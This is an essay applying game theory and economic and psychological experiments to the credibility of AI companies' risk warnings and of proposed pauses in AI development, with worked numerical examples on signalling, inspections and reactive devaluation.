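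A company could do better by giving up control over what it reports. If the think tank could commit in advance to the same rule for making recommendations, the lawmaker would always follow them, and the think tank's average payoff would rise from 1 to 5/3. An AI company might come close to this by agreeing to let outsiders run a fixed set of tests and publish the results before it knows what they are.

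### Advisers with opposite biases

A government can also ask someone else. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision maker consults two experts in turn. Both know the facts, and each hears what the other has said. Consulting the second expert never helps the decision maker if both are biased in the same direction, but it always helps if their biases are opposed. A longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can then bring out the whole truth.

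In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI development. Each company trains its own models and sees its own test results, so if both find the same danger separately, that is something like a repeated experiment. The second call would add nothing to the first if both companies would profit from the limits and knew the same facts. The objection that they share an interest is therefore strongest when both rely on the same published evidence.

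A government can balance such a warning by hearing from an informed party that wants lax rules. David Sacks and the investors who oppose Anthropic's proposals have the opposite bias, but they don't see what happens inside a laboratory, so they can challenge the company's reasoning better than its data. A frontier developer that doesn't want to slow down would fit the model better. Officials would learn from its detailed objections which parts of a competitor's evidence were weak, and they could be fairly sure of any point it conceded.

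Arrangements like this can fail if an adviser makes an honest mistake. In some equilibria with two advisers, the decision maker punishes any disagreement by choosing a policy both of them dislike, which keeps them honest but would be disastrous if one had misread the data. Wolitzky describes a more robust method for problems with more than one dimension, asking each adviser about the part where it has no stake. Suppose one company would gain from strict rules on training large models and another from strict rules on giving models away. The government should ask the first company about the rules on giving models away and the second about the rules on training. It needs to know the direction of each company's bias, but not its size.

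Adding an independent adviser doesn't always help. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) compares a politically aligned but less informed adviser with a better-informed but more biased one. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may have to drop the aligned adviser to keep the biased one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the biased adviser instead. A government that sets up its own AI institute can therefore change what the companies are willing to tell it.

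### When investors hear the same warning

Company warnings are usually public, so investors hear them too. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can give a speaker a reason to be truthful. An example with invented figures shows how this could work for an AI company.

Suppose a company gains $5 billion if the government believes a true warning and $3 billion if it believes a false one. The true warning is worth more because the company also wants to avoid the disaster. Investors who believe a warning expect slower growth, so they value the company less. The company loses $3 billion in value if the danger is real, since growth would have slowed anyway, and $5 billion if it isn't.

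In a private meeting with officials, the company would warn them whether or not the danger was real, so they would learn nothing from the warning. It would never warn investors privately. If it warns both publicly, it gains a net $2 billion when the warning is true and loses a net $2 billion when it is false. It therefore warns only when the danger is real, and both audiences can believe the warning.

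The result reverses if investors take a warning as proof of powerful technology and value the company more highly. The company then benefits from both audiences' reactions and will warn regardless of the facts. So the charge that safety warnings are advertising is partly a claim about share prices, which outsiders can observe. Global markets fell after four AI companies endorsed a potential pause in September 2026, which fits the case in which investors punish warnings. But one day's trading is weak evidence of how a single company's value would respond, and honesty depends on the response its executives expected when they spoke.

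A company can also tell the two audiences different things, stressing danger to officials and growth to shareholders. Having two audiences disciplines the company only if each can hear what it tells the other. But a company with no wish to mislead its regulator may stay silent if its warning would be public. Wolitzky notes that when a speaker shares one listener's interests but not the other's, private talk may inform the first listener while public talk informs neither. Confidential reporting to a regulator therefore makes sense if the company and the regulator want much the same thing, and public warnings make sense if the company would gain from misleading the regulator and lose from alarming investors.

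### A reputation for honesty

Companies speak to governments many times. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a listener who is unsure of an adviser's motives and judges them by the adviser's past behavior. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also works out when an adviser gains more by using a good reputation to mislead the listener than by preserving it.

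Suppose a company gains $10 million a year from being believed, and one false warning would win it a law worth $40 million but permanently destroy its credibility. The lie loses money if the company expects to need its credibility for another ten years, but makes money if it expects to need it for only three. Reputation is therefore weakest as a safeguard when one decision matters far more than all the later ones, as could be the case with a binding international pause.

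The theory also assumes that the listener eventually finds out whether the adviser was right. That assumption is reasonable for a forecast that models will be able to write a certain kind of software by next year, but it holds less well for a warning of catastrophe. If the government acts on the warning and nothing happens, the policy may have prevented the disaster, or the warning may have been wrong. A developer can build a track record by making smaller claims that the government can check, but a company planning to deceive the government later would do the same.

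Concern for reputation can also stop an honest adviser from speaking. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants what the decision maker wants but worries about seeming biased. Suppose the government thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. A sincere company warns only when it sees danger, which is half the time, and an opportunistic one always warns. A warning then lowers the probability that the company is sincere from 50 percent to 33 percent, while a reassurance raises it to 100 percent.

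A sincere company that has seen a real danger therefore has a reason to keep quiet this year, so that officials will listen to it next year. If it warned and the danger proved real, its reputation would only return to 50 percent, because both kinds of company would have warned. Morris shows that if an adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information.

On this account, accusations of self-interest can do harm even when they are reasonable. They make it riskier for any company to warn of danger, and sincere companies may be the first to stop warning. The effect depends on which bias people suspect. If officials mainly suspected AI companies of hiding danger, as they might suspect a cigarette maker, a sincere company would be tempted to exaggerate the danger to prove its independence. Some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating danger and others suspect them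 of hiding it, so a company that protects its standing with one group may damage it with the other.

### Advice against the speaker's known leaning

A warning from someone who would rather not give it should carry extra weight. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Calvert argued that a rational decision maker may even prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one who is just as easy to consult.

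Suppose officials put the chance of severe danger at 10 percent and would order a pause only if that rose above 50 percent. A neutral but fallible adviser warns 80 percent of the time when the danger is severe and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. A warning from this adviser raises the probability to 31 percent, which is too low to change the decision. An adviser who dislikes pauses warns 40 percent of the time when the danger is severe and 2 percent of the time when it isn't. This adviser misses most severe dangers, but a warning raises the probability to 69 percent and the officials order the pause.

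Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where mistakes have serious consequences for leaders and an unexpected objection from a biased adviser can alert them to one. For AI policy, the argument suggests that officials reluctant to order a pause should listen for warnings from people who are just as reluctant, and give much less weight to reassurances from the same people.

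Economists have studied the political version through the example of Richard Nixon, the anti-communist American president who visited communist China in 1972. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) assumes that voters know less than the politician about the state of the world and are unsure of his or her ideology. Under some conditions, an incumbent party's electoral prospects improve when it proposes a policy less typical of the party. A policy's credibility then depends partly on who proposes it. In *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998), only a right-wing president can credibly signal that a left-wing policy is desirable. That model separates disputes about information, which everyone could in principle resolve, from disputes about values. An opponent of regulation who endorses a pause tells the public something about the danger only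 if the earlier opposition rested on a judgment of the facts.

Such reversals are rare. Cukierman and Tommasi found in a 1997 working paper that they are more likely after extreme and improbable events. A government that waited for the most committed opponents of AI regulation to change their minds would get a strong signal, but possibly very late.

The argument also requires people to agree on which way the speaker leans. Anthropic's calls for a slowdown run against its interest in selling better models, but they fit its long-standing concern about AI risk and its alleged interest in freezing its lead. Listeners will find the calls surprising, and give them weight, only if they have the sales interest in mind and not the other two motives. OpenAI's call for limits is harder to dismiss as typical, because Sam Altman had earlier complained of Anthropic's "fear-based marketing", but a company's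 commercial position can change as quickly as its view of the danger. Experiments can test whether real listeners give extra credit to people who argue against their own interest.

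## Game theory: when rivals can believe an offer to stop

A promise to stop training is harder to judge than a warning, because rivals have to predict whether the company will still want to keep it once they have stopped.

### A promise anyone would make

The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise can be uninformative even when both sides would be glad to keep it. Farrell and Rabin present the example as two hunters who can catch a stag only together, or rabbits separately. For two AI developers deciding whether to stop training, the payoffs would be:

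| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 9, B gets 9 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| A continues | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If A expects B to stop, A does best by stopping too, since 9 is more than 8. If A expects B to continue, A should continue, since 7 is more than 0. The same holds for B, so it is stable for both to stop or for both to continue.

Now suppose A says "I will stop". A wants B to believe this whether or not it is true, because B's stopping raises A's payoff from 0 to 9 if A stops and from 7 to 8 if A secretly continues. A would say the same thing in both cases, so B learns nothing from the statement.

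B also needs to be very confident that A will stop before stopping makes sense. If p is the probability that A stops, B gains by stopping only if 9p > 8p + 7(1 − p), which requires p > 7/8, so B should keep training even if it is 85 percent confident that A will stop.

Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. They call the promise self-committing, meaning that if A thinks B believes it, A does best by keeping it. Joseph Farrell had earlier suggested that the order of events matters. If A decides what to do and then speaks, Aumann's objection is compelling, but if A speaks first and decides afterwards, "matters are rather unclear". Laboratory results are mixed. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found that promises made before the decision worked well, while Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*,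 found support for Aumann. By Farrell's reasoning, a company's offer to stop is more informative if the company makes it before committing to its next big training run rather than after.

A modest penalty for breaking the promise would make it informative. Suppose a developer that promises to stop and then continues loses 2. It would get 6 by continuing after its rival stopped, less than the 7 it would get if neither had stopped. A developer that planned to continue would therefore no longer make the promise.

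A pause is harder to sustain in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this game to represent the view that countries should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. Each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so neither would keep a promise to stop, even if the other believed it.

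The two games differ mainly in whether racing alone beats stopping together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing overrate racing alone, because the winner would also risk losing control of its AI or provoking a preventive war, and might not dominate anyone. If these risks bring the value of racing alone below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game like Aumann's. A rival who thinks the danger is exaggerated will still see a prisoner's dilemma, and will expect even a sincere proposer to break its promise.

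### Why rivals hide what they know

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a deal would spare both of them the losses of war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The first would win a war with 60 percent probability, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. On average, the first state can expect 40 from war and the second 20, so both would do better with any division that gives the first state between 40 and 80.

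Two states may miss deals that both prefer to war if each has private information about its own strength or willingness to fight. To get more territory, one state could claim an 80 percent chance of winning even if its real chance is lower. The other state knows this and discounts the claim, so a state that really is that strong can't prove it by saying so. Fearon called this reason to exaggerate an incentive to misrepresent.

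Developers negotiating a pause would have similar incentives. A developer with a secret breakthrough would want to appear to have nothing to gain by cheating. One that would gladly stop on any terms might pretend to be reluctant so that it could get better terms, and its rivals could then conclude that it never meant to stop.

Talk between adversaries can still be informative when it has consequences. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models threatened states that can build arms, change alliances or strike first, as well as fight or back down. Adversaries' statements can then change what they believe about each other's intentions, because a hostile statement risks provoking one of these responses. If a laboratory announces that it will never slow down, its rivals may speed up, so the announcement is easier to believe than a friendly one that carries no such risk.

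### How fear alone can start a race

Two developers may race even though both would rather stop. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two players who decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither arm, but would arm if it expected the other to. There is a small chance that a player prefers to arm whatever the other does, and neither player knows which type the other is.

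An example with invented figures shows how the small chance spreads. Suppose a developer that races against a stopped rival gains 10, and one that stops while its rival races loses 90. Racing also has a downside, in money and danger. Only the developer knows the size of its downside, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 9 to 49. If p is the chance that the rival races, a developer will race when its downside is below 10 + 80p.

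Only the 2.5 percent of developers with costs below 10 would race against a rival that was sure to stop. But a 2.5 percent chance of facing one of them is enough to make everyone with a cost below 12 race, which is 7.5 percent of developers. That makes everyone with a cost below 16 race, which is 17.5 percent. The next steps bring the figure to 37.5 percent, then 77.5 percent, then everyone. Both developers therefore race, even though there was a 95 percent chance that both would have preferred a joint stop.

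Baliga and Sjöström found that talking beforehand can reduce the probability of an arms race to almost zero, as long as players who always prefer to arm are rare enough. The messages have to reveal something about who is more likely to arm. General assurances of goodwill wouldn't change anyone's beliefs, because every type of player would give them. Even with informative messages available, the players could ignore each other and race.

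Someone who calls a rival's offer a trick is in effect claiming that the always-race type is common. Talks may well fail if that is true, and they may fail for the same reason if it is false but developers believe it.

### How an accuser can provoke a race

Baliga and Sjostrom (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add a third party, an extremist who sends a public message to both sides. When aggression by one side makes the other more aggressive, a hawkish extremist can make both sides act hawkishly and leave them worse off. The message can be an act of violence. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* says the two economists had in mind cases like the 2008 terrorist attack in Mumbai, which raised tensions when Pakistan's president wanted better relations with India.

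A public accusation could have the same effect on a joint pause. Suppose two developers, A and B, have Aumann's payoffs and each is 90 percent sure the other will stop, which is just enough for both to stop. A commentator then says that A plans to keep training in secret, and B's confidence falls to 85 percent. B still thinks A will probably stop, but 85 percent is too low, so B should now keep training. A heard the accusation too and expects B to react this way, so A also keeps training, even though A knows the accusation is false.

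An accuser who owns shares in chip makers or runs a laboratory that expects to win the race would gain from this, so B should look for details it can check, such as a data center that A hasn't declared.

Baliga and Sjostrom show that when aggression provokes aggression, a dovish extremist can't manipulate the two sides as a hawkish one can, so peace campaigners can't simply cancel out the accuser. When aggression by one side instead makes the other back down, a hawk can't manipulate anyone, but a dove's message makes one side more dovish and the other more hawkish. The AI race might resemble this second case if smaller developers would give up once a competitor pulled far enough ahead. Persuading one developer to pause could then lead another to speed up.

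### What a believable signal has to cost

If talk isn't enough, a developer can send a costly signal. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), applies this idea to states that make concessions to reassure each other. For rivals to tell a sincere party from an opportunist, the cost of the concession must satisfy:

opportunist's gain if rivals believe it < cost < sincere party's gain if rivals believe it

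An opportunist here is a rival that would secretly carry on after the others stopped. A rival that wants the pause to freeze its lead has less reason to cheat, so the others would object to the terms rather than doubt that it will comply.

Suppose a sincere developer gains 10 if its rivals believe it, and an opportunist gains 4. If sending a signal reduces the sender's payoff by 5, the sincere developer still gains 5 but the opportunist loses 1, so only the sincere developer sends it. Any reduction between 4 and 10 would have the same effect, but with a reduction of 3, both would send the signal.

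Now suppose the opportunist gains 12, because it can overtake rivals that have stopped. Only a sacrifice above 12 would deter it, but the sincere developer won't give up more than 10. No sacrifice that is the same size for both can distinguish them, so the sincere developer can't prove its sincerity this way.

A penalty that falls mainly on cheats can solve this. If inspectors catch a secret training run half the time and the fine is 26, an opportunist expects to lose 13 by cheating, more than the 12 it gains. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer 5 percent of the time, it expects to lose 1.3, much less than its gain of 10.

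In 1997 Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal: sunk costs, which a state incurs whatever it does later, and tied hands, where it incurs costs only if it breaks its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a later classification by Kai Quek that adds two more kinds. The examples here apply Quek's classification to an AI pause.

| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Possible example |
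|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Delaying its own training before anyone else agrees to |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Paying for resident inspectors every year |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Signing a contract with large fines |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Leaving a deposit with a third party |

Anthropic's six-week training delay was mostly a sunk cost, so it did little to make a later broken promise more expensive.

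Some actions both cost money upfront and change an actor's later incentives. Slantchev (2004) points out that a country that mobilizes its army pays for it whether or not there is a war, and also improves its chances in one, which makes backing down less attractive. A developer that wants to show restraint might do the equivalent by selling some of its chips. It would lose money now and find it harder to rejoin the race later.

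### When the aggressor gains more from trust

Patell and Guest study how the United States could assure other governments that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. This promise is about using AI rather than stopping its development, but in both cases a rival must decide whether to trust someone who may later benefit from that trust.

In their model, a rival that doesn't trust the United States can start a preventive conflict, in which each side loses c. If the rival does trust it, a restrained United States gains c by avoiding the conflict, while an aggressive one gains c plus a further V from then dominating the rival. If c is 10 and V is 2, the gains are 10 and 12, as in the second case above. The aggressive type always gains more from trust, so it will accept any sunk cost that the restrained type would accept.

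Tied hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least V, because then neither type will break it and the rival can accept it without finding out which type it faces. A penalty that large may be hard to arrange when the prize is domination. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish a country that dominates them.

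The country's intentions could also change. In the model, a rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained United States later turns aggressive is no more than c, the rival's loss from conflict, divided by its loss from domination. If the rival would lose 10 from conflict and 100 from domination, a chance above 10 percent is enough to make it act. A single election could plausibly create that much doubt. Companies change their minds too, as Anthropic did when it gave up its safety pledge in February 2026.

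An automatic penalty would depend less on anyone's later resolve. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which any participant could complain of a serious violation. UN sanctions would then return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest also discuss making AI systems refuse to help attack other countries, but developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and other governments would have trouble confirming that no secret system existed.

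Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals aren't sure that AI will bring such dominance or that the United States would abuse it. Several imperfect measures together might then keep a rival from acting, even if none of them proved good intentions.

### When a pause serves both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a country's own interests. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans in nearly all economically relevant work. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, so they have a stake in the answer. The paper's assumptions and formulas are public, though, so anyone can check what follows from them.

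Two countries each choose whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing control of the AI is a loss of C for each country. The winner loses control 15 percent of the time if it raced and never if it paused. Racing improves a country's chance of winning. In one version, the loser gets nothing and a small technical advantage matters a great deal. The table shows the smallest C at which each country would pause, first for two equal countries and then for a leader with a 73 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice.

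| | Equal countries | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the other pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Pauses even if the other races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 13.4 |

If both countries agree that C is 2, the leader would keep to a joint pause and the follower would break it. Even if the leader's offer were sincere, the follower would have a good reason to refuse, because a pause leaves it with only a 27 percent chance of winning. The follower could fairly say that the terms favor the leader, and the leader could fairly say that the follower would cheat.

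When C is between 2.8 and 4.3, each country pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise, so the game is again like Aumann's. Sharing the benefits makes a pause easier. If the loser of a safe race gets 0.3 instead of nothing, equal countries will keep to a joint pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6.

The model's "pause" is closer to pacing, because a country that pauses can still build superintelligence and win. In the model, the countries also play only once and agree on the value of C. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, polls, a summit declaration and new government safety institutes. Most of these required governments to give up little, so they are weak evidence of how much a government would give up for a pause.

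### Why an agreement may expire

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds secret cheating and paid inspections. Two countries each get a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With inspections, a country that discovers cheating can restart its own program, which reduces the cheater's payoff to 1.0.

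If q is the probability that cheating is discovered in time, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q. Cheating stops being worthwhile once q reaches about 32 percent, so even inspections that are far from perfect can deter it. At that level, though, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Cheating becomes harder to deter as a pause goes on. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it makes most of its progress by copying and would have less and less to copy. Both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, so a secret program that starts later moves faster. One that started a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would take 5.7. Inspectors would then have less time to find it, so the countries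 would have to pay for more intensive inspections.

Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. In the example, the necessary inspections become too expensive once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Changing one assumption at a time moves that date considerably.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
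|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| Follower has the leader's computing power and relies on its own research | Never holds |

The visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout, so a leader would be wrong to cite its unchanged lead as proof that the agreement is safe. Rivals have reason to be more suspicious of an offer of a long pause with no review dates than of a shorter, renewable one. The results also suggest that limits on new chips could make a pause last longer, since computing growth is among the inputs that most affect the date.

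Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the exact months aren't forecasts. The example also assumes that the decisive moment is when a cheating follower overtakes the stopped leader. In Gan's calculation, a leader that waited until the scheduled end of a three-year pause would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts. If only building that AI first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

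The leader's threat to restart must also be believable. Gan's main example uses milder risks than the scenario it is based on, in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. With that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause can then hold only until month 10.4. A government that thinks a race would probably end in disaster may therefore be unable to deter cheating by threatening to race.

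## Experiments on promises and on who makes the proposal

If Aumann was right, two players who promise each other to stop should behave as though nobody had spoken. Economists have tested this by paying people to play such games, and have found that players often believe an anonymous stranger's promise more than the theory warrants. Psychologists have run separate experiments in which people judge the same proposal under different authors' names, and have found that people rate a plan lower when they think a political adversary proposed it.

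### Promises to stop

Charness paid 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students, an average of about $10 to play ten rounds with changing partners. The two moves, neutrally labeled A and B, correspond to continuing and stopping in the pause example. In the main version, one player in each pair wrote down their intended move, the other read the note, and then both chose. Some groups played without notes, and in others the sender had to choose before writing. Another group played a prisoner's dilemma.

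| Version | Senders who promised to stop | Pairs in which both stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No message | None possible | 16% |
| Message, then choice | 95% | 86% |
| Choice, then message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then choice | 79% | 2% |

Talk made a very large difference in the main version, contrary to Aumann's prediction, though senders kept their promises barely often enough to justify trusting them. One set of payoffs was Aumann's multiplied by ten, so the threshold for trusting the sender was again 87.5 percent. Senders in that game kept 79 of their 89 promises to stop, or 89 percent.

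When senders chose first, most of them still promised to stop, but results varied among the six groups of six players. Two groups stopped almost every time, two soon gave up on stopping and two stayed mixed. By the strictest of Charness's statistical tests, these results weren't significantly different from play without messages.

In the prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to stop 71 times and kept 7 of those promises. A preference for keeping written promises therefore can't explain the main result. In the main version, senders kept their promises largely because a sender who expected to be believed did best by stopping.

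Clark and colleagues got a much less encouraging result from 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Both players typed their intentions into a computer at the same time, saw each other's messages and then chose. In the game with Aumann's problem, both players promised to stop on 130 occasions, but both kept the promise on only 32 of them (25 percent). In a comparison game, a player who planned to continue had nothing to gain from the other player's stopping, so neither had a reason to lie. Both players promised to stop on 148 occasions in that game, and both kept the promise on 137 of them.

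In Aumann's game, messages raised the share of pairs in which both players stopped from 5.5 to 18.5 percent. But they also raised the share in which only one player stopped, from 27 to 47 percent, and a player who stopped alone got nothing. Those frequencies imply that average earnings fell slightly, from about 649 points a round without messages to about 638 with them.

The payoffs don't explain why the two experiments' results differ. Charness repeated the Manchester game in Barcelona with 24 people, and both players stopped in 84 percent of pairs. The remaining differences were that messages went one way instead of both ways, they were written on paper instead of a screen, and the players came from a different university. Charness drew no firm conclusion about which of these mattered. Two-way messages aren't always worse. In an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, they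 produced the best joint outcome 90 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for one-way messages, though players in that game had no reason to lie.

A single developer's offer looks more like the Barcelona notes, and a joint declaration by several companies looks more like the Manchester exchange. The resemblance is loose, so neither success rate is a reliable forecast. A safer conclusion is that people facing the same payoffs can trust each other to very different degrees, depending on how each side expects the other to interpret a promise.

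Clark and colleagues' third game gave players a positive reason to tell the truth about their plans. Agreements to stop held on 18 of 25 occasions, but players announced that they would stop only about half the time, and most pairs ended up continuing. Each player earned 900 points if both continued and 1,000 if both stopped, so they had little to gain by risking a stop. Developers who think a race would be almost as good as a pause might turn the pause down even if they fully believed the offer.

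### Warnings from a speaker with a known bias

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's model of biased advice. The three main sessions had 92 participants, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a sender saw a number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number. The sender earned most if the receiver overshot it by a fixed amount, the bias, which both players knew. For example, a sender with a bias of 4 who saw a 3 wanted the receiver to choose 7.

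Cai and Wang used correlations to measure how much information got through, where 1 means two quantities move in step and 0 means they are unrelated. Each cell below gives the theoretical correlation for the most informative equilibrium, then the actual one.

| Bias | True number and message | Message and choice | True number and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
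| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

Less information passed as the bias grew, which is the main pattern the theory predicts. But senders with a bias above 0.5 told more of the truth, and receivers relied on them more, than the theory predicts. Messages still had some value with a bias of 4, where the theory predicts they would be worthless.

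The messages were still badly inflated. Senders with that bias claimed to have seen a 9 in 332 of 580 rounds. The true number in those rounds averaged 6.0, and receivers chose 6.6 on average. When senders claimed a 5, the true number averaged 3.3 and receivers chose 4.3. Receivers corrected for the exaggeration, but not by enough. They earned about 66 points a round and could have earned about 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned about 37 points, but would have earned 29 if receivers had ignored them.

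More truthful messages didn't always produce better-informed decisions. At the two middle biases, the receivers' choices followed the true number less closely than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang trace this to mismatched pairs. Some senders told the truth, while others named the number they wanted the receiver to choose. Some receivers believed the message, while others subtracted the bias. A receiver who subtracts will treat an honest sender as if they had exaggerated, and a receiver who believes an exaggerator will choose the number the exaggerator wanted. If officials discount all AI companies' statements by the same amount, they will likewise treat the candid companies as if they had exaggerated.

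One group played 31 rounds with a bias of 4, but practice moved them no closer to the theory's predictions. Deference to experts didn't seem to explain the receivers' trust, because they relied on senders about as much when they knew that the sender's own information was sometimes wrong. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, later found similar excess truthfulness among Taiwanese participants, who played a five-number game and a simpler three-number game.

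Telling the listener about a conflict of interest may even make matters worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When the researchers told the estimators about this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An AI company accused of self-interest could also start to exaggerate more.

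### The same plan under different names

The receivers in these games knew the other player's bias but, unlike political opponents, had no quarrel with them. Psychologists have studied how such a quarrel affects the way people judge a proposal. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995), a book chapter, describes reactive devaluation, which means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it.

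In the best-known demonstration, from the Cold War, Constance Stillinger, Michael Epelbaum, Dacher Keltner and Lee Ross asked passers-by in the San Francisco area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent judged it even-handed or favorable to the United States. The share was 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

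The result is famous, but later writers usually cite the paper as an unpublished manuscript. Ross listed it as under review at a psychology journal.

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) provides better-documented evidence. In the first study, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they were told it was Palestinian. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. These studies tested the same idea as the Gorbachev experiment with different people and materials, so the case for reactive devaluation doesn't depend on that experiment.

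Maoz and colleagues also found that reactions didn't depend only on nationality. Jewish hawks, who favored a harder line, thought that a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Arab respondents suspected the same about its effect on their own people. Jewish doves did not react this way. The hawks rated their own government's plan poorly, apparently because they thought the government's aims differed from theirs. The American quarrel over Anthropic is similar in that critics treat a company from their own country as the opposing side.

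A speaker's identity can also help. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a statement about how much power the courts should have, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when arguing for weaker courts but was very persuasive when arguing for stronger ones. We would expect this from Calvert's argument about biased advisers, though a criminal's interest in lenient courts is much clearer than an AI company's interest in a pause.

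### When a discount is reasonable

The passers-by in the Gorbachev experiment could have been reasoning sensibly when they judged the same plan differently depending on who was said to have proposed it. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements*, a study of Israeli attitudes, points out that it is not necessarily irrational to believe that "what is good for them is bad for us." Someone who isn't sure what a proposal is worth can reasonably learn something from who supports it. Few passers-by could have worked out how a missile treaty would affect the balance of power, but they could guess that Gorbachev had.

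Bayes' rule shows how much a listener can reasonably discount a plan because of who proposes it. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be good or bad for the listener's country. If an adversary would offer it with probability 0.3 when it is good for the listener's country and 0.6 when it is bad, the offer lowers the chance that it is good to one in three. If neutral analysts would support it with probability 0.6 when it is good and 0.3 when it is bad, their support raises that chance to two in three. An unprejudiced listener would then be twice as confident in the plan when it came from the analysts. These probabilities are invented and aren't directly comparable with the Gorbachev survey results, but the example shows that a gap as large as 80 against 44 percent needn't involve any prejudice.

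The researchers had made up some of the labels, but that doesn't affect this argument. The respondents didn't know, and they were entitled to treat the author's name as evidence.

The argument works best when one side's gain is the other's loss. Arms cuts and AI pauses are supposed to protect both sides from a shared danger, and an adversary who fears that danger has a reason to offer terms that help everyone. If such an adversary would make the offer with probability 0.5 when it is good for the listener and 0.4 when it is bad, the offer now *raises* the chance that it is good from 50 to 56 percent. Whether a rival's name should count against a proposed pause therefore depends on how much the two sides' interests conflict, which they usually disagree about too.

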